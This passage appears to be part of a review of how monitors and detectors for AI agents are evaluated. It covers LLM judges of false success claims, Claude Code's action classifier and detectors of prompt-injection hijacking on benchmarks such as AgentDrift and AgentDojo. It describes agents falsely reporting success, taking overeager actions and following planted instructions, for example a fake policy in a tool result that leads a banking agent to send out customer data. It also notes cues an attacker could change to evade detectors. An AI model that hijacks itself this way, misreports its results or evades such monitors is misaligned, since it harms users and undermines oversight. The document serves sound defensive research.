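Five LLMs judged a sample of runs under several sets of instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved the highest AUROC, 0.640. Classifiers that use only the frequencies of words and word pairs reached 0.83 to 0.85 on tasks they hadn't seen in training. One of them took about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for an LLM judge.

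Advani argues that confident language misleads the judges. Across three judges, failed runs looked more complete when the agent closed with confident language than when it admitted failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged best when Advani removed the agent's closing message, and giving the model the full task specification didn't improve on that result.

Advani also reports that the classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge when each flags the same share of runs. This comparison isn't quite fair, because false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test data and 45% of the judge's. A judge that flags 10% of runs can catch at most 22% of the false successes when they make up 45% of the runs. The false-positive rates below, calculated from Advani's recall and precision figures, allow a fairer comparison.

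| Share of runs flagged | Classifier: recall | Classifier: false-positive rate | Judge: recall | Judge: false-positive rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 51% | 1.5% | 6% | 4.1% |
| 10% | 72% | 5.4% | 13% | 7.6% |
| 20% | 89% | 15% | 25% | 16% |

The classifier still wins easily. In every row it catches several times as many false successes at a lower false-positive rate.

Part of its advantage may come from the labels. Advani labelled a failed run as a false success only if the closing message contained a phrase such as "successfully" or "has been", but he included successful runs whatever their wording. A classifier can therefore score somewhat better just by detecting those phrases. The phrases probably don't explain the whole advantage, because a classifier trained without the closing messages did almost as well as one trained only on them.

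A second test, on a benchmark called AppWorld, gave an AUROC of 0.95 for the classifier and 0.54 for the best judge, but this result doesn't count against the judges. The agent failed its task in every run, and the AUROC measured how well the scores separated runs where it claimed success from runs where it reported failure. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task. A perfect judge would have given both groups the same score, for an AUROC of 0.5, because the right answer was always no.

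The tau2-bench result is good evidence that a cheap classifier can beat a general-purpose judge at finding one known kind of failure in a familiar setting. But the classifier needs labelled examples, and its AUROC fell to 0.67–0.70 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

### Judging steps and judging sessions

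These scores aren't directly comparable, because some monitors judge steps and others judge whole sessions. If any flagged step flags the whole session and mistakes are independent, a monitor with a false-positive rate of 0.1% per step would flag 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%, of harmless 200-step sessions. If 0.2% of sessions were bad and the monitor caught 90% of them, only about 1% of the flagged sessions would be bad. To flag 0.1% of harmless sessions, the monitor would need a false-positive rate of about 0.0005% per step. Since mistakes may cluster in the same sessions, developers should measure the session rate instead of calculating it from the step rate.

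Long sessions also make recall look better than it is. Suppose a monitor flags a random 5% of steps. If bad sessions have 40 steps and harmless ones have 13, it flags at least one step in 87% of the bad sessions and 49% of the harmless ones. Its balanced accuracy is 0.69, although it does not detect misbehaviour. Comparing bad and harmless sessions of similar length avoids this mistake.

Session-level scores undercount false alarms when a monitor interrupts the agent. A harmless session with ten false alarms counts as one false positive, the same as a session with one, but the agent receives ten refusals. Such a monitor needs scores for both sessions and individual actions.

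### Predicting early or predicting surely

Some monitors are designed to warn before anything bad happens. *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* (Zolfagharian, 2024) presents SMARLA, a monitor of this kind for reinforcement-learning agents. It groups similar states using the agent's Q-values, which are estimates of the total future reward from each possible action. From the groups of states the agent passes through, it predicts whether the run will end in a safety violation. Zolfagharian tested it on an agent that balances a pole on a cart, one that drives an underpowered car up a hill, and one that drives on a highway.

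The prediction becomes more certain as the run goes on, so waiting gives a more reliable warning but leaves less time to act on it. At each time step, SMARLA estimates the probability of a violation, with a confidence interval. Zolfagharian compared three rules, which give a warning when the upper end of the interval, the probability itself or the lower end, respectively, passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50%, a violation will occur at step 60, and the predictions are as follows.

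| Time step | Probability of a violation | Confidence interval | Rule that first gives a warning |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 30 | 40% | 25% to 55% | Upper end |
| 40 | 55% | 40% to 70% | Probability |
| 50 | 70% | 55% to 85% | Lower end |

Using the upper end leaves 30 steps to prevent the violation, compared with 10 for the lower end. But the upper end also passes the threshold in every run where the probability or the lower end does, and in some others, so at a given threshold it catches at least as many violations and raises at least as many false alarms.

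Zolfagharian measures both F1 and how much of the run remains when the warning comes. Which rule is best depends on how rare violations are and what a warning leads to. Suppose the upper-end rule catches 95% of violations with a false-positive rate of 5%, and the lower-end rule catches 80% with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. If 0.2% of runs end in a violation, precision is 0.04 for the upper-end rule and 0.44 for the lower-end rule. The upper-end rule's earlier warning could still be better if it only makes a car slow down briefly. If it stops the car on a highway, about 26 false alarms for each violation caught would probably be unacceptable.

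*PreAct-Bench* shows that early prediction is hard for language models. Gemma3-27B had an average F1 of 0.84 when it saw every step before the first openly unethical one, but an F1 of 0.26 when it saw only the first 40% of those steps.

### What developers report about real agents

Anthropic has measured error rates for the two-stage classifier in Claude Code. gu-log (2026), a technology blog, summarises the results.

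| Test data | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 10,000 real tool calls | False-positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* gives the same rates for the full system and describes the 10,000 calls as internal requests.

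The first stage alone would have a higher balanced accuracy than both stages together (0.925 against 0.913), with recall measured on the real overeager actions. But if one tool call in 1,000 were overeager, then in 100,000 calls the first stage alone would catch 93 of the 100 overeager ones and wrongly block about 8,500 harmless ones. Both stages together would catch 83 and wrongly block about 400. Adding the second stage would therefore raise precision from 1% to 17%, but ten more overeager calls would get through.

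Calculating the system's actual precision requires knowing how common overeager actions are in real use. If they were one call in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, precision would be 2% instead of 17%. The miss rate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%, because it is based on only 52 cases. Those cases may also be easier to recognise than overeager actions that nobody noticed.

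The false-positive rate is measured per tool call, so a harmless session with 50 calls would have an 18% chance of at least one wrongful refusal if mistakes were independent. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that one customer found a refusal in roughly 10% of its session transcripts. Wrongful refusals alone could produce that figure if sessions averaged about 26 calls. Anthropic presents the figure as evidence that the classifier is useful without being disruptive, but it doesn't separate correct refusals from wrongful ones.

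The classifier's recall also varies greatly with which bad actions it is tested on. In a comparison described by Hyrax, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 937. People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test that placed permitted and forbidden targets close together.

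| Bad actions | Number | Share blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | 94% |
| Dangerous commands in the comparison with people | 1,053 | 89% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 83% |
| Borderline actions in the stress test | 142 | 19% |

In the stress test, Claude Code also blocked 22 of 111 harmless actions, or 20%. Its balanced accuracy was therefore 0.50, no better than chance. Part of the reason is that Claude Code sends only the riskier actions to the classifier, and the results imply that 51 of the 115 misses never reached it. But even among the riskier actions, Claude Code blocked 30% of the bad ones and 32% of the harmless ones. Another Claude model labelled the actions and humans verified the labels, but labels are least reliable for borderline cases. The test still shows that a recall of 83% or 94% may not apply when the difference between permitted and forbidden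 actions is subtle.

OpenAI has described a monitor that reviews the actions of its internal coding agents after the fact. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation triggered a highest-severity alert.

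If there were at least ten million trajectories, the monitor raised a moderate alert on no more than about one in 10,000, so its false-positive rate at that level can't be much above 0.01%. The counts don't put a limit on how much misbehaviour it missed. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, which is encouraging, but the reports cover only misbehaviour that somebody noticed.

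Estimating recall would take a very large random sample. If the monitor caught half of all cases serious enough for a moderate alert, a random sample of 10,000 trajectories would contain at most about two such cases.

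## Do test scores hold when bad behaviour is rarer and the agent's tools are new?

Most operators don't have thousands of labelled sessions from their own agents, so they have to choose a monitor based on published scores. But their agents probably misbehave less often than the ones in a benchmark and may use different tools. Abbasi and colleagues measured how much these differences matter for detectors of hijacked LLM agents, meaning agents that follow instructions an attacker has planted in a tool's output.

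### What eleven evaluations left untested

Abbasi and colleagues first audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read records of agents' behaviour. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test sets that contained both normal and anomalous behaviour. At 86%, a program that flagged every session would have a precision of 0.86. None of the evaluations varied the share of attacks, and six didn't test the detector on data from a second benchmark or source. The audit wasn't a systematic review, so it may have missed some detectors.

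*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026), one of the eleven, shows how much precision depends on the share of runs that are attacks. Its system blocks 94.3% of successful hijackings and allows 95.1% of harmless runs, a balanced accuracy of 0.95. By the audit's count, 81% of the test runs were attacks. At that share, about 99% of the runs it blocks would be attacks, a precision of 0.99. With the same error rates, precision would fall to 0.28 if 2% of runs were attacks, and to 0.04 at the running example's 0.2%.

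### Two benchmarks and six detectors

Abbasi and colleagues took most of their data from a synthetic benchmark. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *AgentDrift*, used an LLM to write 12,536 sessions of agents working in email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. The sessions consist of 4,000 ordinary harmless sessions, 5,536 successful attacks, 1,500 attacks that the agent resisted, and 1,500 hard negatives.

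In one attack, a banking agent looks up the fees for a loan, and the result contains a fake policy that tells it to send customer information to an outside address. The agent then registers that address as a payment beneficiary. In one hard negative, an email asks for a document to be sent to an audit address, but the address belongs to the user's own company and the agent does only what the user asked. When Pinjari and Saint-Germain had the same LLM check the finished sessions, it rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives because it mistook their suspicious content for attacks. A manual check of 1,200 sessions of all kinds found that 99.6% were labelled correctly.

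The second benchmark was AgentDojo, which uses its own check to determine whether an agent was hijacked. Abbasi and colleagues used 2,294 hijacked runs and 392 harmless runs, all recorded from five LLMs. They separately scored another 4,987 runs in which the attack failed.

They tested detectors of increasing complexity, along with a monitor that needs no training.

| Detector | What it reads |
|---|---|
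| Behaviour model | Ten features, such as the session's length and how many different tools the agent used |
| Combined model | The same ten features, and how often the agent called each tool |
| Sequence model | The order of the tool calls, and the ten features |
| Step-embedding model | The name, arguments and output of each call, which a language model converts to numbers |
| Word model | Words and word pairs in the full text of the session |
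| AlignmentCheck | The user's request and the agent's actions, without the tools' output |

The behaviour, combined and word models are logistic regressions, which add up weighted features to estimate the odds of an attack. The sequence and step-embedding models are small neural networks. The step-embedding model follows a design from Pinjari and Saint-Germain's *DriftNet* (2026). They report an F1 of 0.983 for their own version but haven't released its code, so Abbasi and colleagues rebuilt it.

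*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's AlignmentCheck, which was designed to read an agent's reasoning as the agent works and stop the agent if its goal changes. Abbasi and colleagues gave AlignmentCheck only the agent's recorded actions, without its reasoning. They ran it with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a commercial one, Claude Sonnet 5.5.

They set thresholds on training data or used AlignmentCheck's own any-step rule. An operator must also set the threshold before anyone knows which new sessions are bad.

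### Rare attacks and hard negatives

The table below shows results on AgentDrift when the test sessions involve the same tools as the training sessions. Precision is calculated on the assumption that 2% of sessions are attacks.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Behaviour model | 0.830 | 0.795 | 0.284 | 0.76 | 0.054 |
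| Combined model | 0.879 | 0.771 | 0.192 | 0.79 | 0.076 |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 0.682 | 0.045 | 0.82 | 0.238 |
| Step-embedding model | 0.998 | 0.796 | 0.001 | 0.90 | About 0.9 |
| Word model | 0.999 | 0.763 | 0 | 0.88 | At least 0.77 |
| AlignmentCheck, Llama | 0.856 | 0.847 | 0.221 | 0.81 | 0.073 |
| AlignmentCheck, Claude | 0.817 | 0.874 | 0.313 | 0.78 | 0.054 |

At a 2% attack rate, the combined model would raise about 12 false alarms for each attack it caught, despite its AUROC of 0.879. At 0.2%, its precision would be 0.008. The sequence model and AlignmentCheck with Llama have nearly the same balanced accuracy, but the sequence model would raise about three false alarms per attack caught, compared with about 13 for AlignmentCheck.

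Balanced accuracy doesn't change with the attack rate, but it does change with the mix of harmless sessions. The combined model flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives. If h is the share of hard negatives among the harmless sessions, then

FPR = (1 − h) × 0.118 + h × 0.387.

| Harmless sessions in the test | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
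|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary only | 0.118 | 0.83 | 0.117 |
| 27% hard negatives, as in the main test | 0.192 | 0.79 | 0.076 |
| Hard negatives only | 0.387 | 0.69 | 0.039 |

The mix of harmless sessions alone can therefore change precision by a factor of three and balanced accuracy by 0.13. An operator can recalculate both measures for a different mix if they know the false-positive rate for each kind of session, but not from a single published rate. For instance, if only 1% of the operator's harmless sessions were hard negatives, balanced accuracy would be about 0.82.

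The difficulty of a hard negative also depends on the detector. Pinjari and Saint-Germain's *AgentDrift* includes a simple test model with six features, such as whether the agent wrote to an address outside the user's organisation. The model flagged 11.6% of hard negatives and 10.5% of ordinary harmless sessions, so the hard negatives were only slightly harder for it to classify.

Test scores also depend on the mix of attacks. The same six-feature model caught 88% of attacks in which the agent served the attacker until the end of the session, 8% of those in which the agent recovered after one or two bad steps, and 23% of those with a single bad step among normal ones. Against ordinary harmless sessions, its balanced accuracy would be 0.89 on the first kind of attack, 0.49 on the second and 0.56 on the third. If attackers switched from the first kind to the second, the model would do no better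 than guessing, even if attacks remained just as common.

### What happens when the tools are new

The more complex detectors did better on AgentDrift partly because they had learned which tools attacks tend to involve. Abbasi and colleagues tested how much the detectors depended on this by hiding the names of some tools during testing. They measured tool coverage, the share of tool calls in the test that used a tool seen in training.

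As coverage fell from 100% to zero, the sequence model's AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.674 and the combined model's from 0.879 to 0.787. The behaviour model's stayed at 0.830 because it doesn't use tool names. The ranking of the three models began to reverse between 78% and 48% coverage. An operator whose agents use new tools for about half their calls could do better with the behaviour model, the simplest of the three, even though it ranked last in the original test.

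The reason is that the detectors received inputs they had never learned to interpret. The sequence model represents each familiar tool with a list of numbers learned in training, and all unknown tools with one shared placeholder. The training sessions contained no unknown tools, so the model never learned useful numbers for the placeholder. When Abbasi and colleagues withheld an entire domain from training, unfamiliar tools raised the scores of harmless sessions by the equivalent of multiplying their odds of being an attack by about 680.

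The combined model has a similar problem. A session with only new tools has a count of zero for every familiar tool, which never happens in training. In the withheld domains, this multiplied the model's estimated odds of an attack by five to seven for every session. Multiplying all the odds by the same number pushes many harmless sessions over the threshold but doesn't change the ranking. The ranking gets worse because the weights of the ten behaviour features were fitted to work together with the tool counts, and they work less well alone.

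Dropout, which hides some inputs at random during training, largely fixes the sequence model's poor performance on unfamiliar tools. Abbasi and colleagues gave each tool in the training data a 20% chance of being replaced by the unknown-tool placeholder, so the model learned to handle tools it doesn't recognise. Its AUROC on familiar tools was 0.943, slightly higher than without dropout. With every tool name hidden, dropout raised the AUROC from 0.674 to 0.794 and cut the false-positive rate from 74% to 7% or lower.

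The next table gives AUROC for detectors trained on four domains and tested on the fifth. AgentDrift's domains share no tools, so every tool in the test was new to the detectors. AlignmentCheck, included for comparison, had no training.

| Detector | Medical | Banking | Web | Email | Coding |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Behaviour model | 0.808 | 0.854 | 0.896 | 0.792 | 0.852 |
| Combined model | 0.745 | 0.828 | 0.862 | 0.739 | 0.814 |
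| Sequence model | 0.639 | 0.736 | 0.726 | 0.671 | 0.695 |
| Sequence model with dropout | 0.747 | 0.848 | 0.870 | 0.766 | 0.811 |
| Step-embedding model | 0.959 | 0.917 | 0.904 | 0.950 | 0.938 |
| AlignmentCheck, Llama | 0.829 | 0.864 | 0.925 | 0.890 | 0.855 |

Dropout brings the sequence model roughly level with the combined model, but the behaviour model still has a higher AUROC in every domain. The step-embedding model is also a neural network, and it beats the behaviour model in all five domains, so complexity isn't the cause of the problem. The step-embedding model processes a new tool's name as ordinary text, which its language model can already represent.

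Most operators will face less extreme conditions than a test in which every tool is unfamiliar. When Abbasi and colleagues withheld parts of AgentDojo in a similar way, the combined model didn't consistently score below the behaviour model. The reversal may therefore be less common with real agents than AgentDrift suggests.

New tasks affect scores less when the tools stay the same. On AgentDrift, a model that used only tool counts had an AUROC of 0.777 in the main test and 0.788 on new tasks, because all the tasks in a domain share one set of tools. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, found a much larger effect on a benchmark where different tasks use different tools. A detector that read tool names and a few other details, but not the content of the calls, scored 0.898 when training and testing used the same tasks and 0.640 when the test tasks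 were new.

Zavrak also found that ensembles of decision trees, a simpler kind of classifier, did better on new tasks than graph neural networks, with an AUROC of 0.975 using the content of the calls, compared with 0.917. However, all the attacked sessions came from one LLM and the harmless ones from eight, so the classifiers may have scored well partly by recognising the LLM instead of the attack.

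### Thresholds that don't carry over

A detector can rank sessions well in a new domain even when its old threshold no longer works there. The step-embedding model's AUROC was 0.904 in the web domain, but its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to 10.6%. Even if it caught every attack, its precision at a 2% attack rate would be at most 0.16, compared with about 0.9 in the original test. In banking, the threshold was too strict, and recall fell from 80% to 35%, so balanced accuracy was at most 0.67.

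Harmless sessions in some new domains get higher scores than those in the training data. AUROC measures only ranking, so it doesn't reveal this shift when all the test sessions come from one domain. Dropout wouldn't solve the problem, because this model has no untrained inputs.

An operator can correct the number of flags without labels by choosing a threshold that flags the desired share of new sessions. Abbasi and colleagues tried this with 200 sessions from each new domain, to match the share flagged in the original test. This reduced the combined model's false-positive rate, which had risen to 50% to 72% with the old threshold, to between 22% and 31%. But if 2% of sessions were attacks, the sequence model would have caught only 12% to 27% of them, because it still ranked sessions poorly.

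### From one benchmark to the other

The hardest test for the trained detectors was to learn from AgentDrift and then find hijacked runs in AgentDojo. None ranked the runs better than chance. To check whether the same designs could detect these attacks at all, Abbasi and colleagues also trained them on part of AgentDojo and tested them on different user tasks.

| Detector | AUROC on AgentDojo after training on AgentDrift | AUROC on AgentDojo after training on AgentDojo |
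|---|---:|---:|
| Behaviour model | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Combined model | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence model | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step-embedding model | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word model | 0.520 | 0.996 |

With its AgentDrift threshold, the combined model flagged 22.5% of hijacked runs and 22.4% of harmless ones. Its balanced accuracy was 0.50, down from 0.79 on AgentDrift.

The detectors more likely failed because they had learned how each benchmark's creators made the attacks than because the tools were new. In AgentDrift, for example, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary harmless training sessions but only 5% of attacked ones. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of hijacked runs and in no harmless run, and a rule that only looked for those phrases had an AUROC of 0.998. Although only 7.5% of AgentDojo's tool calls involved a tool from AgentDrift, new tools can't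 fully explain the failure. The step-embedding and word models also failed, and both had performed well with new tools within AgentDrift.

The same phrases also appeared in 94.7% of runs where the attack failed, so the rule detects attempted attacks rather than hijacked agents. Some detectors relied on cues that an attacker can change, so their scores may overstate how well they would work against someone trying to avoid detection.

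Pinjari and Saint-Germain had already warned about shortcuts in AgentDrift. In four of the five domains, most fictional users and companies appeared only in attacked sessions or only in sessions that weren't attacked. Looking up each test session's user and company in the training data classified 86% of sessions correctly, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. Abbasi and colleagues retrained their detectors so that no user or company appeared in both training and testing, and found no clear drop in AUROC, which suggests that the detectors didn't depend on that shortcut. Removing names and digits also made almost no difference to the word model, which could still use many other patterns in the text.

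AgentDojo results also depend on whether failed attacks count as harmless. When Abbasi and colleagues added the 4,987 failed attacks to the harmless runs, the combined model's AUROC rose from 0.473 to 0.626, although the model and its scores hadn't changed. The AUROC rose because the model had given failed attacks lower scores than ordinary harmless runs. An operator who wants to know about attempted attacks would count them as positives, and the same scores would then give a lower AUROC.

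### A monitor that needs no training

AlignmentCheck did much better on AgentDojo, with an AUROC of 0.930 with Llama and 0.934 with Claude. It checks whether an action serves the user's request, which is relevant in either benchmark. Hijacked agents can therefore be detected in an unfamiliar setting, and the trained detectors probably failed because they learned from a single benchmark. But Meta had tested AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo before releasing it, so its score there may be too optimistic.

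The classifier also depends on informative tool names. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names in AgentDrift, the classifier's AUROC with Llama fell from 0.856 to 0.765.

Good ranking did not give AlignmentCheck usable flags everywhere, and the best choice of LLM depended on the benchmark.

| | Recall | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy | Precision at 2% | Precision at 0.2% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
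| Llama, AgentDrift | 0.847 | 0.221 | 0.81 | 0.073 | 0.008 |
| Llama, AgentDojo | 0.900 | 0.173 | 0.86 | 0.096 | 0.010 |
| Claude, AgentDrift | 0.874 | 0.313 | 0.78 | 0.054 | 0.006 |
| Claude, AgentDojo | 0.883 | 0.038 | 0.92 | 0.320 | 0.044 |

With Claude, the false-positive rate was about eight times as high on AgentDrift as on AgentDojo. AgentDrift's hard negatives may account for some of the difference, and Llama may have had an advantage on AgentDrift because a version of Llama wrote the sessions. At a 2% attack rate, an operator would expect about two false alarms per attack caught based on the AgentDojo result alone, but about 18 based on the AgentDrift result alone.

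The AgentDojo figure for Claude is also imprecise because the false-positive rate of 3.8% comes from only about 15 false alarms in 392 harmless runs. At a 2% attack rate, the 95% interval for precision is 0.20 to 0.59.

AlignmentCheck was better than the word model at ignoring attacks that failed. It flagged 21% of them with Llama and 6% with Claude, while the word model flagged 31% even after training on AgentDojo.

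### How far the results generalise

Abbasi and colleagues tested transfer between only one pair of benchmarks, in one direction. The two benchmarks differ in their tools, tasks, attacks and labels, so the study can't show which difference caused the trained detectors to fail. One LLM, GPT-4o, also produced 81% of the hijacked runs. But giving each LLM the same weight among hijacked runs as among harmless ones barely changed the results, with an AUROC of 0.486 for the combined model and 0.940 for AlignmentCheck with Llama.

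The researchers fixed their predictions for AlignmentCheck before running it, but when they wrote the final plan they already knew roughly how most of the other analyses would turn out. Independent replication would therefore be valuable, and should be practical because they have released their code and every response from AlignmentCheck. The study dates from October 2026, and nobody appears to have published a replication or a reply yet.

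*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested classifiers that detect malicious prompts on 18 datasets and also found lower scores on new data. With Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when the test dataset was new. Many of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier could label those prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier identified the dataset correctly 96.6% of the time.

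Scores fell much less for Fomin's classifiers than for the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues moved between benchmarks. Training on many datasets instead of one may have helped Fomin's classifiers, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

There is also some evidence that more varied training data helps when the agent's underlying LLM is new. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, trained a model to predict whether an agent would succeed at a task, and tested it on new tasks. When trained on runs by one LLM, the model had an average AUROC of 0.86 on that LLM's runs and 0.80 on other LLMs' runs. When trained on runs by two LLMs and tested on runs by a third, it averaged 0.84.

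That method needs a few labelled runs of each new task (here, four successes and four failures). Benchmarks have enough failed runs to make this practical, but four bad sessions of the same task would be hard to find at a prevalence of 0.2%.
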